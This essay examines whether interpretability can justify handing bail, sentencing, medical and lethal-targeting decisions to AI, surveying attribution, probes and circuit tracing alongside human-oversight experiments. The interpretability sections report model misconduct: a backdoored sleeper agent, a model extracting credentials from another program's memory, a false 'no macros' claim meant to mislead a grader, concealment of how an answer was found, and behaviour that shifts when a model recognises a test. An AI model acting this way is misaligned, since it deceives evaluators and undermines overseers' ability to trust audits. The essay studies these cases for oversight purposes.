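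Interpretability could help us assess the complaint about correlations. Suppose a system rules that a landlord must return a deposit, and researchers trace how it reached that ruling. They might find that it picked out the repairs clause, established that the landlord never gave the notice the clause requires, and applied the clause. Or they might find that the landlord's letters resembled those of other landlords who had lost. The second finding would prove De Oliveira right about that system, but the first describes something much more like a reason about the case. We can't tell which kind of system we have just from knowing that it was trained on statistics.

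Even when researchers can read the reasons for a decision out of a system, one might say that the system itself hasn't given any. A judge who gives reasons does more than report what moved her. She presents them as good reasons, commits the court to deciding similar cases the same way, and lets the loser challenge them on appeal. A trace of a computation does none of this. Anyone can see from a simple bail score that two missed hearings raised a man's total, but the score includes no claim that missing two hearings is a good reason to jail him. A language model can write an opinion that makes such claims, but the reasons it writes may not be the ones that produced the result.

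A court could close part of this gap by publishing the system's opinions as the court's own and requiring the system to follow them until a higher court overturned them. The court would then be giving the reasons, as it does now when it issues an unsigned opinion or when a judge signs a clerk's draft. Researchers would need to check that the published reasons were the ones that produced the decision.

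De Oliveira would still want a human to write the decision. The losing party's main interest seems to be having someone who can defend the decision, whoever wrote the first draft. But a judge can't honestly defend a decision unless she has thought about the case and agrees with the outcome, and by then she has more or less decided the case herself. So if courts must give reasons that a judge can honestly defend, they can make heavy use of an explained system, but they can't delegate the decision to it.

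### A judge who could stand trial

In a 2019 article, *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argued for keeping human judges for a different reason, which is that in a democracy the people who judge others should be open to judgment themselves. They call this role-reversibility, and their main example is the jury. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft could one day be the defendant, but a machine could not. They suggest that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Brand and Nannini make a similar point about the bank employee who might one day need a loan, but Brennan-Marquez and Henderson tie theirs to self-government.

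Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, describe role-reversibility as a reason to keep some judgments human even if machines become superior "in every utilitarian sense". They add that it makes mercy easier, and that a humane legal system depends on mercy, which cannot be automated even in principle. No explanation of a machine's decision could answer this argument, because a machine can't go to prison, however well people understand it.

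The argument suits jurors better than professional judges. A judge who sets bail for accused burglars is subject to the same law, but is very unlikely ever to need bail. If being subject to the law is enough, a similar argument could apply to a machine. The legislators who adopt it and the voters who elect them would also be subject to its decisions, which gives them a reason to keep those decisions humane. Role-reversible judges might then not be the only way to get humane justice.

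Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could reply that legislators choose a rule without a particular defendant in front of them, while mercy is a response to a particular person. That seems right about mercy. But judges may find it easiest to imagine themselves in the place of defendants who resemble them, and a defendant unlike the judge might reasonably prefer a rule. The argument is also stronger for sentencing, where judges often have some freedom to be lenient, than for predicting whether someone will come to court.

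### Whether there is a right to a human decision

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq 2020) starts from cases that seem to call for such a right. In one, an automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, and she was refused federal housing assistance. The error was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq points out that people design every such system, so a right to some human involvement would be too easy to satisfy. The right has to require that a person exercise judgement after the machine has dealt with the individual. This requirement about timing resembles Heyns's objection to deciding in advance who will die.

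Huq considers four possible grounds for the right. It might make decisions more accurate across the population. It might protect people's interest in taking part and offering reasons. Machine decisions might be defective in themselves because they lack reasons or individual attention. Automation might also harm society, for example by shifting power. Huq concludes that none of these grounds justifies a general right to a human decision, and proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. In the ordinary sense, a forecast is well calibrated if, among defendants it gives a 30 per cent chance of missing court, about 30 per cent do miss it. Huq's right is broader and includes due process, privacy and equality.

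In *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, a Psyche essay on appeals against grades, Huq explains that people have a claim to be "treated by a well-calibrated instrument", not a claim to a correct decision. Individual appeals might reduce errors, but they might also add to them. Solove and Matsumi (2024) give some support to the worry that appeals add errors, since they find that people often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output. But they don't conclude that we should leave the decision to the algorithm. They think it tends to rely on what people can measure and leave out the rest, which changes the nature of the decision, and that it may never be ready for the moral and emotional side of judging people.

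Even if the background check is well calibrated and right about nearly everyone, Taylor still needs a way to get her record corrected, and Huq's inclusion of due process suggests that she should have one. A person need not make the correction, since better matching of names and birth dates might have worked as well.

Huq's more important concession is that machines should not decide where a decision involves ethical or otherwise morally charged judgement, or where there is nothing suitable to predict. Huq also thinks machines cannot feasibly decide many matters that now go to trial, though they could handle the predictive parts of bail and sentencing. So Huq's scepticism about a right to a human decision covers the forecast that a man has a 30 per cent chance of missing court. It does not obviously cover the judgement that 30 per cent is enough to jail him. Officials could make that judgement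 once, for everyone, by setting a threshold, but somebody has to make it, and explaining the forecast will not show that they chose well.

### Medicine without mechanisms

Doctors also have to separate what will probably happen from what to do about it. Alex John London's *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) is mainly about prediction. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they give lithium for bipolar disorder although its mechanism is still uncertain. Evidence that these drugs work justifies their use. Plausible theories about disease, however, have led doctors to adopt treatments that later turned out to be useless or harmful. London argues that when causal knowledge is this patchy, tested accuracy matters more than the ability to explain a result. He would limit each system to the tasks for which it has been validated.

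McCarthy proposed much the same standard for psychiatric programs, and it is hard to dispute for a system that reads scans. If later tests show whether the patient had a tumour, the system is like the gambler who picks winning horses.

A program's record is harder to judge where experts disagree about the right answer. Moor discusses MYCIN, a 1970s program that used more than 200 rules to advise doctors on antibiotics and could explain how it had reached a conclusion. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75 per cent of its recommendations acceptable. But they disagreed with one another about some therapies, so its record was not perfectly clear, and its explanations gave doctors another way to check the program.

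A system that recommends treatments also differs from a drug such as aspirin, because it has to rank the options by some criterion. In *Computer Knows Best?* (2019), Rosalind McDougall objects that IBM's Watson for Oncology, which ranked cancer treatments by survival, built in a judgement about what patients should care about. Some patients would give up months of life to avoid severe side effects. McDougall wants developers to build systems that can take account of each patient's values.

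London can accept this without giving up his argument, because a patient can't weigh months of life against side effects without accurate forecasts of both. And if the developers chose survival as the goal, they can say so without anyone looking inside the program.

The problem is harder if a system learned to imitate doctors' past choices. Suppose those doctors seldom offered surgery to people over 80 because they assumed that old people would not want it. The system may have picked up this assumption although nobody wrote it down, so opacity is part of the objection here. Interpretability research could help to find the assumption. Someone could also find it by changing the patient's age and seeing whether the recommendation changes, but only if they thought to try it.

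Even after the assumption is found, an 82-year-old who does want surgery needs to be able to reject the ranking or have the hospital redo it with her own priorities. Moor would let computers make medical decisions if they save lives, but he holds that they should never decide our basic values or the priorities among them. So the human decision owed in her case is her own. A doctor may be the best person to help her make it, but that depends on what helps patients, which could vary by treatment. The case for a doctor's help is most plausible in psychotherapy, where talking to another person may be part of the treatment.

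### Consent, authority, or neither

Explanation matters less in much of medicine than in court because patients can consent. A patient can agree to follow an opaque system if she knows how well it performs, what it is designed to do and what her alternatives are. She doesn't need to know how it works, just as she doesn't need to know how lithium works before agreeing to take it. Her consent means less if the hospital offers nothing else, and an unconscious patient can't give it.

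Consent also can't settle who gets the last intensive-care bed, since one patient's consent to a ranking doesn't bind the other. Here the hospital is exercising authority over people with competing claims, which makes it more like a court. An explanation would let both families check that the hospital followed its published rule.

A court needs authority over a defendant, though not his consent, and good performance doesn't provide that authority. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* recommends that institutions the public already recognises as authoritative set the rules for AI systems. A legislature could, for instance, debate and enact the threshold for detention. An explanation would then let the defendant and the public check that the system applies that threshold, but it could not show that the legislature had the power to hand the decision to a machine. In Kieffaber's imaginary democracy,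 the legislature is assumed to have that power, while De Oliveira and the defenders of role-reversibility would deny that it does.

Unlike a patient, the conscript washing in the river hasn't agreed to anything, and unlike a court trying a defendant, the army attacking him doesn't claim to govern him. The law of war lets the army kill him anyway. An explanation of the drone therefore can't inform his consent or establish the army's authority over him, but it can help the commander decide whether to launch the drone, and help investigators and the army's own public judge that decision afterwards. If the conscript had the explanation, he could use it to hide, or to surrender in a way the drone would recognise. Helping him surrender is valuable, and an army could publish how to surrender to its drones without revealing much about how they find their targets.

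## Technical tests: what interpretability can certify today

The full-explanation test supposes that everyone has a complete and faithful explanation of the system, but nobody can yet produce one for a large neural network. Researchers can produce partial explanations. A court or an army needs to know whether these can certify a stated property of the system, meaning whether they are strong enough evidence for others to rely on that property without checking it themselves. The answer depends on the kind of system and on the property.

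### Models people can read

One way to get a faithful explanation is to use a model simple enough to be its own explanation. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, proposed this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She argued that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if a readable one performs equally well. A separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong about some cases, because if it matched the model on every case, people could use it instead of the model.

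One of Rudin's examples is a short list of rules for predicting whether the police will arrest someone again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. A computer found this list by searching through possible rules. On data from a Florida county, the list was about as accurate as a commercial risk score that US courts use.

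For a model like this, a faithfulness test only has to check that the court's software runs the published rules, for example by checking a sample of its predictions by hand. The rules can still mislead people about the world. They don't show why the police arrest young men more often, and a readable rule that uses zip codes can discriminate by race without mentioning it. A model also stops being readable when it has too many rules, since nobody can keep 500 of them in mind.

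Bail systems usually work from a modest number of recorded facts, so a state can probably have a fully explained one now. The drone's decisions are much harder to explain, because it works from video and a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that show which training pictures a new image matches, but a neural network still computes the match, and it may rate images as similar when they look quite different to people.

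### Which parts of the input mattered

When a network is too complex to read, researchers can try to find out which parts of an input mattered to a particular output. A feature attribution gives each part a score. One common method calculates how much a slight change to each pixel would change the output, and displays the results as a heat map. For the drone that killed the farmer, the map might highlight his irrigation pipe.

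To test the map, investigators can edit the pipe out of the video and run the software again. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, express this kind of test as a formula. They apply it to a network's internal parts, but it works for pixels too. The effect of a part is

*s* = *M*(original) − *M*(part replaced)

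where *M* measures the behaviour of interest, here the software's confidence that the man is a fighter. If its confidence is 0.9 with the pipe and 0.3 without it, the pipe's effect is 0.6. An attribution method is faithful to the extent that its scores agree with these measured effects over many inputs.

Attributions often fail such tests. Barez and colleagues cite findings that heat maps can highlight features the model is insensitive to, and that different methods can disagree substantially about the same input. One expert might tell the dead farmer's family that the pipe was decisive, and another that it was the field behind him. Editing the video would help settle this, but not perfectly, because a picture with a crudely erased pipe may look unlike anything in the training data, and the output may change for that reason alone.

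### Looking for a concept inside the network

As a network processes an input, its internal units take on numerical values called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that uses these activations to predict whether a concept is present in the input. Researchers train it on the activations from many inputs, each labeled for whether the concept is present. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain information about the concept.

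A network may not use the information that a probe finds in it. Suppose a probe can read applicants' race from the activations of the hiring system that rejected April, although nobody gave the system that data. The system might be ranking people by race, or it might only encode race as a by-product of processing zip codes. A flexible enough probe can also find patterns in noise, so researchers train it on random labels as well. If it does almost as well on those, its success on the real labels is weak evidence that the network encodes race.

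To find out whether the system uses race, researchers can try to remove the information. If *h* is the list of activations and *w* is the direction in which the probe reads race, they replace *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*w* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

and see whether the rankings change. If they do, that is evidence that race made a difference, although the removal may have disturbed something else as well. If they don't, the system may still be using race, because it may hold the same information somewhere else. Other methods share this asymmetry. It is much easier to show that a network uses something than to show that it doesn't.

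Probes can still be good alarms. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a "sleeper agent", a language model that behaves normally until a trigger appears in its input. The researchers built a probe from pairs of exchanges in which the model answered yes or no when asked if it was doing something dangerous. These exchanges included neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, yet the probe scored over 99 per cent at telling triggered inputs from ordinary ones, on a measure where guessing scores 50. It hardly mattered whether the model used the information the probe detected, because an alarm only has to go off at the right time. But the researchers thought the probe worked because the trigger changed the activations so much. A flaw that arose by accident might be harder to detect than one that researchers had planted.

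### Taking the network apart

Unlike a probe, which can only find a concept that someone has thought to look for, a sparse autoencoder can suggest concepts that nobody had in mind. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations at any one time as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Researchers look at the inputs that activate each feature most strongly and label it accordingly. They can test the label by turning the feature up or down and watching what the first network does.

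Even a reasonable label can be a poor guide to what a feature does. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the abilities and safety of its language model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a programming task for which the model lacked the necessary credentials. The model tried to extract them from another program's memory, and a feature that researchers had labelled as representing unsafe or risky code was active at the time. Turning this feature up strongly suppressed the search for credentials, and the model often refused outright to continue, although the label might suggest that it would become more reckless.

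A sparse autoencoder may also reproduce a network's activations accurately while computing them in a different way. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says his interpretability team at Google DeepMind spent most of 2024 on these tools. They were good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but simple probes did better when the team already knew which concept it wanted to detect.

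Researchers use circuit tracing to try to show how features combine to produce an output. They train a replacement for part of the network, built from features, and run a single prompt through it. They then draw a graph with an arrow wherever one feature directly affects another, and prune it until a person can follow it. If a system orders a landlord to return a deposit, the graph might lead from features for the repairs clause, through features for the missing notice, to the ruling. To test this, researchers disable those features in the original network and see whether the ruling changes. They can also disable everything else and see whether the ruling stays the same.

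According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour. Networks often have backup routes to the same output, and components outside the circuit may handle unusual cases, which tend to end up in court. Computing time is another problem. Training the stand-in for a nine-billion-parameter model can take thousands of processor hours, and the survey calls doing the same for the largest models intractable. That may be too pessimistic, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 lists attribution graphs, which circuit tracing produces, among the tools the company tried on that model.

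The stand-in also creates what Barez and colleagues call the proxy fidelity problem. Two networks can give the same outputs through different internal computations. If researchers search the stand-in for a circuit that produces deception and find none, the original network may still contain one. Barez and colleagues suggest training stand-ins so that swapping a feature has the same effect in both networks, or proving a limit on how far the two computations can differ. Until researchers can do this well enough, finding nothing in a stand-in can't certify that the original lacks what they were looking for.

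### Explanations in words

Some tools turn activations into words, because most people would rather read a sentence than a graph. A researcher can insert an activation into a prompt that leads the model to repeat whatever the activation represents, or train a second model to answer questions about activations, such as what goal the first model is pursuing. Anthropic calls its version an activation verbaliser.

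A verbaliser's answer may be fluent but wrong. It can infer roughly what the input was from the activations, then make up a plausible explanation, as anyone who had read the input could. Barez and colleagues report that recent studies found such failures to be severe and widespread. A fair test has to ask about something that the activations contain but the input doesn't reveal, such as a secret that researchers have trained into the model.

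The simplest explanation of a language model's answer is the reasoning that many models write out first, which people can read without special tools. To test whether this reasoning is faithful, researchers can change a fact in the input and see whether the answer and the reasoning change together. If a system for sentencing burglars gives a longer sentence when only the defendant's name is changed to a foreign one, and its reasoning never mentions names, the reasoning omits something that affected the result. Researchers can also compare the reasoning with the model's circuits or with the effects of altering its activations.

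Mythos Preview's written reasoning may have left something out in one case. Someone asked it to complete a task without using macros, which are small programs that automate steps. It used macros anyway, and put a line at the top of its script declaring that it had used none. According to Anthropic, the verbaliser's output described this as a trick to mislead whatever would grade the task, but the model had written nothing about a grader. The false line is visible in the script, but the evidence of a hidden motive comes from the verbaliser, whose explanations are of doubtful reliability, as is the model's own written reasoning.

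### Standards for an explanation

Researchers have judged these methods by different standards, which makes it hard to know how much any result is worth. Barez and colleagues complain that published examples are often carefully selected, and that explanations get credit for being persuasive even when nobody has checked whether they are faithful. They propose evaluating every method on five dimensions:

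- Attribution faithfulness is whether the importance a method assigns to parts of a network matches what happens when researchers alter those parts.
- Completeness is how much of the behaviour those parts account for.
- Stability is whether the findings survive changes that shouldn't matter, such as a reworded prompt or a different random starting point.
- Causal validity is whether the parts are necessary for the behaviour, sufficient for it, and specific to it.
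- Human interpretability is whether people who have the explanation understand the system better, for example by predicting its behaviour more accurately, which only experiments on people can show.

One measure of completeness compares a network's errors before and after researchers replace some of its activations with a reconstruction. Suppose the average error is 2.0 normally, 5.0 with those activations deleted, and 2.3 with the reconstruction. The reconstruction has recovered (5.0 − 2.3) / (5.0 − 2.0), or 90 per cent, of the performance lost through deletion. But a mistake that affects only farmers carrying pipes at dusk would make almost no difference to an average, so its cause could easily lie in the 10 per cent that the reconstruction did not recover.

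An explanation can also pass good tests and still be incomplete. In 2023 Chughtai and colleagues explained how small networks learn a kind of abstract arithmetic. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered another. In 2025 Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete and proposed an account that covered them. These networks were tiny and performed a task that mathematicians understand completely, so an expert witness explaining a much larger network's decision to jail someone should presumably be more cautious.

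Barez and colleagues conclude that interpretability can't guarantee safety by itself and should be one of several safeguards, alongside behavioural tests and monitoring. They want researchers to report exactly what they searched. For example, researchers might write that they found no deception circuit among the features with the top 10 per cent of attribution scores, rather than claim that none exists. Barez and colleagues would generally let developers deploy AI without complete transparency if it met well-defined practical standards, except in special cases such as high-stakes domains, which surely include killing and imprisonment. If the exception means that systems in these domains must be completely transparent, neural networks can't yet meet that requirement.

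### What Anthropic found inside its models

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed evidence of what these methods add in practice. Its findings call for caution because the company was examining its own products, although several of them are unflattering to it.

Anthropic audits its models by having another AI system put them in staged situations and checking how they behave. This works only if a model behaves the same way outside the audit. For Mythos Preview, the researchers first removed transcripts in which something had told the model it was being tested, then used the verbaliser to look for signs that the model still recognised a test. They found no signs in 83.0 per cent of its turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4 per cent, and awareness of a test in 7.6 per cent. In most of the turns that showed awareness, the model had written nothing about being tested. In one scenario, a customer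 of a credit union hinted at suicide while asking about account beneficiaries. The model responded with concern and suggested crisis services, while the verbaliser's output described the exchange as a safety test. By comparison, the researchers found signs of test awareness in only seven of about 2,700 turns of real programming work at the company.

Someone who read only what the model wrote would have missed most of this. The researchers also tested whether the awareness mattered by suppressing the activations associated with it in an earlier version of the model. Misbehaviour rose moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with people trying to misuse it. Deception and power-seeking changed little, and the model still misbehaved less than its predecessor. So the ordinary audits had made the model look somewhat safer than it was, and the researchers would have found it hard to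 say by how much without access to its internals.

Internal evidence can also bear on intent, which a court would consider when judging a human defendant. In another task, Anthropic's researchers told the model not to look at certain database records. It wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. The model submitted the answer without disclosing how it had found it, and widened its stated margin of error so that the result wouldn't look suspicious. Features associated with cheating were active after the answer appeared, but not when the model wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident and concealed this deliberately.

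Anthropic warns that the verbaliser may invent details, and treats a concept as well supported only if it comes up consistently. It also reports that a separate probe for awareness of testing was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbaliser, and that many of the analyses used early versions of the model. For the false line about macros, nobody tested whether the hidden reasoning about a grader affected what the model did.

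The company also gave this evidence little weight when it judged the overall risk. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the same model relies mainly on behavioural audits, monitoring and experience with earlier models, and cites only a "limited amount" of work on the internals of recent models as further reassurance. For a later model, Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that internal evidence indicated the model was aware that its reckless actions were transgressive as it took them. In a report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning behaviour contrary to what its developers intended, as "low" instead of "very low". Anthropic said it did so because recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests had increased its uncertainty, not because of anything researchers had found inside a model.

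Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that awareness of testing may be more common than the company believes, and the problem seems to be growing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a post by a writer using the name cheema, examines the system card for Mythos 5.2. By the company's measure, awareness of testing shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of that model's audit transcripts, up from 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. These figures count whole transcripts, so they aren't comparable with the 7.6 per cent for Mythos Preview, which counts turns. Cheema complains that the card gives little idea of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. An army that relied on such an audit to buy a weapon would need that information.

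### How much a clean result is worth

Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a bail system has some serious hidden flaw. An audit catches 80 per cent of such flaws and raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of sound systems. Of 1,000 systems like this one, 100 have the flaw and the audit misses 20 of them. Of the 900 sound systems, 855 pass. The chance that a system has the flaw even though it passed is therefore

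(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.95) = 0.02 / 0.875 ≈ 2.3%

The audit is worth doing because it cuts the risk by more than three quarters. But about one in 44 systems that pass is still flawed, and a court could use each flawed system on thousands of people.

The 80 per cent detection rate is also hard to establish. Auditors can plant flaws and count how many they find, but real flaws may be harder to spot. If the audit catches only 40 per cent of real flaws, the chance that one remains after a clean result is 6.6 per cent, not 2.3. A second clean audit with the original error rates would reduce the 2.3 per cent to about 0.5, provided that the two audits make their mistakes independently. If both miss the same flaws, the second adds almost nothing. This is a good reason to combine internal and behavioural tests, which are likely to fail in different ways.

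Another approach is to ignore the internals and run many trials. If a weapon wrongly fires on civilians in a fraction *p* of encounters, the chance that it makes no such mistake in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the army can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. If it expects 10,000 encounters, that could still mean about ten wrongful attacks. To lower the bound to one in a million, it would need three million trials without a failure.

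The formula works for a completely opaque system, but the trials have to be representative. Trials in a desert are weak evidence of how a system will perform on farmland in the irrigation season. If the system can recognise trials, no trial is quite representative. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34 per cent of runs on a task that tempted it to cheat, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 per cent. These are quick and tentative results from one artificial task. Still, a perfect record over a million trials would be much weaker evidence of how a system would behave in real use if it behaved well because it recognised them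 as trials. Interpretability can help by showing whether the system distinguishes trials from real use.

### Whether high reliability is possible

Nanda doubts that any method will make people highly confident that AI systems far more capable than humans are safe, unless there is a breakthrough. Every explanation leaves something out, and nobody knows how much of a model they would have to understand to rule out a hidden flaw. Even 99 per cent might not be enough. He thinks behavioural tests have equally deep problems, so he favours combining imperfect methods. He is somewhat uncertain of this view, partly because AI systems may soon do much of the research.

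In his talk, Nanda describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to show no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests because it could tell they were tests. The researchers recorded its activations on prompts about being tested and on prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted the difference. This seemed to stop the model from treating the tests as tests, which made them informative again. The method was crude, and Nanda says his field's long effort to reach a near-complete understanding of models had contributed nothing to it.

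*The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, is more hopeful and presents interpretability as a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. The main argument for this view is that a deceptive system could tell its examiners whatever they wanted to hear, but disguising its internal computation would be much harder. The probe that detected the sleeper agent supports this. Some optimists add that nobody needs to understand a whole model, because engineers who understood 99.9 per cent of one could run only that part.

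The suggestion is clever, but people can understand each of a million small rules and still not foresee what the rules will do together. The argument about disguise applies only to systems that people have learned to read. So far the evidence favours Nanda's view, since the methods that work best detect particular things and none comes close to a full account. That could change quickly if AI systems took over the research, although Barez and colleagues report that current tools for reading activations have given AI investigators no clear advantage over behavioural testing.

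In decisions about weapons, jail and hospital beds, deception is often not the main worry. A drone's image classifier can mistake a pipe for a gun without deceiving anyone. Nanda's point about incompleteness still applies to the classifier, because the people who examined it may never have thought of pipes. The point applies much less to a bail system with ten readable rules.

### What each argument would need

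Some moral arguments about delegation require interpretability to explain a single past decision, others require it to provide assurance about every future decision, and a few require nothing technical.

| Moral argument | What someone would have to certify | What present methods support |
|---|---|---|
| A commander is culpable only for risks she could have known about | How the weapon will treat people it has not yet encountered | A limit on the failure rate in conditions like those of the trials, and suggestions about which faults to look for |
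| Someone must be able to tell a victim's family why the weapon fired | What caused one past output | A partial account, which investigators can test by editing the video or disabling features |
| People must be able to contest the rule that decided their case | The rule, and the facts that counted under it | A full statement for a readable model. For a neural network, tests of particular facts, with no assurance that the list is complete |
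| A decision must not depend on race or religion | That a factor played no part | For a readable model, a direct check of the rules, plus an audit for facts that stand in for race. For a neural network, evidence that a factor did play a part, but no proof that it did not |
| A court's published reasons must be the ones that decided the case | That a written opinion matches the computation behind it | Tests that can expose a false reason, but cannot yet guarantee a true one |
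| A weapon should spare people for the right reasons | That it responds to surrender and not to bare heads | Tests of each rival explanation that someone thinks of, such as showing it surrendering soldiers in helmets |
| Delegation is acceptable if the system has a good record | That it will behave in use as it did in trials | The 3/*n* limit if the trials are representative, which is hard to show for a model that recognises tests |
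| Only a person may decide to kill or condemn someone | Nothing about how the system works | No technical result would answer this argument |

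## Experiments: what explanations change in overseers and in public judgement

A faithful explanation of a bail score does not help a judge who misreads it or never looks at it. Researchers can find out whether explanations help people only by testing them with people, which they rarely do, as *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) reports.

The existing experiments are relevant to delegation in two ways. Some test whether explanations help an overseer catch a system's errors, which would make it easier to leave the decision to a human. Others test whether explanations change people's minds about whether a machine may decide at all, which would be evidence of what they objected to.

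### Automation bias

Even a system as accurate as a judge will make mistakes, and a human overseer is there partly to catch them. The main obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other information contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

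These gaps overstate the harm somewhat, because they combine the help people got from right suggestions with the damage from wrong ones. Still, more than half of the wrong suggestions led even very experienced readers to a wrong rating. If a judge treats risk scores like this, she formally makes the decision, but the score determines who goes to jail. People who hope interpretability will prevent this think she would notice the bad scores if she could see the reasons for them.

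### A price model with nothing hidden

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. Everyone in an experiment saw the same apartments and predictions, but some participants also saw exactly how the model worked, which is about as full an explanation as a model can have. The simpler version of the model used two facts about each apartment, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

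People who saw the simple model's workings were better at guessing what it would predict. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw a black box, even though copying it would have made their own predictions more accurate.

The last apartment in the first experiment was an invented one-bedroom with three bathrooms. The model priced it far too high because it gave so much weight to bathrooms. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to its price than people who couldn't. The difference was small, roughly a fifth of a standard deviation when calculated from the published test statistics. It was about a third of a standard deviation when the researchers repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices closer to the US average.

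Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd apartment. In the fourth experiment, they tested this by showing some participants a message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Everyone who saw the message corrected the model more, and the disadvantage of seeing its workings essentially disappeared. That disadvantage had also been absent in the third experiment, where people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model.

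The participants were members of the public paid a few dollars to price apartments, so the result may not carry over to judges. The researchers, however, did find the flaw by reading the model's weights. They saw that it would overvalue extra bathrooms and designed the three-bathroom apartment accordingly. The explanation therefore revealed the flaw to people who studied the model beforehand, but not to people using it one case at a time.

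### Clinicians with a biased model

In a study published in JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 clinicians at US hospitals to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians saw an AI model's estimates for some of the patients, and half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the chest X-ray the model had relied on.

Some of the models were deliberately biased, including one that gave any patient aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps revealed such biases by highlighting irrelevant features such as low bone density.

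Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. An accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heat maps. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with heat maps. The difference between those two losses was not statistically significant, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of heat maps ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. Heat maps may therefore have helped a little, but even a 7.2-point improvement would leave more than a third of the 11.3-point loss.

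Jabbour attributes the result to clinicians having to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. A bright patch over the ribs shows which part of the image influenced the model, but the clinician still has to work out that the model was using bone density, that bone density indicates age, and that age is a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia. An explanation that stated the reason, such as "this patient is over 80", might have worked better. Supporters of interpretability can therefore blame the heat maps, but that reply doesn't work for the apartment-price experiment, where the explanation was plain and complete.

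### Later medical trials

Later research has found mixed effects, and the average benefit seems to be small. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, covers 13 studies comparing clinicians' performance with and without explanations. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and made it worse in two. In one of the sounder studies described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent when they were given the AI's prediction. Adding a heat map brought it to 88.5 per cent, but this further gain was not significant.

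Explanations may help more when they use a profession's own terms. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9 per cent accuracy with AI support alone and 82.7 per cent when explanations were added. The gain was statistically significant, though 20 of the 76 did worse with explanations.

Explanations can also persuade people without informing them. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations containing examples seemed to make a model easier to interpret, but people who saw them relied more on its wrong recommendations. Language models can now write a fluent case for almost any prediction. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), such explanations made people rely more on the AI without making them more accurate on average, and the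 persuasive ones slowed their decisions.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) show in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* how an aid can raise average accuracy and still weaken oversight. They asked 46 physicians, nearly all qualified dermatologists, 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with the sources it cited, judged whether the sources supported it, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

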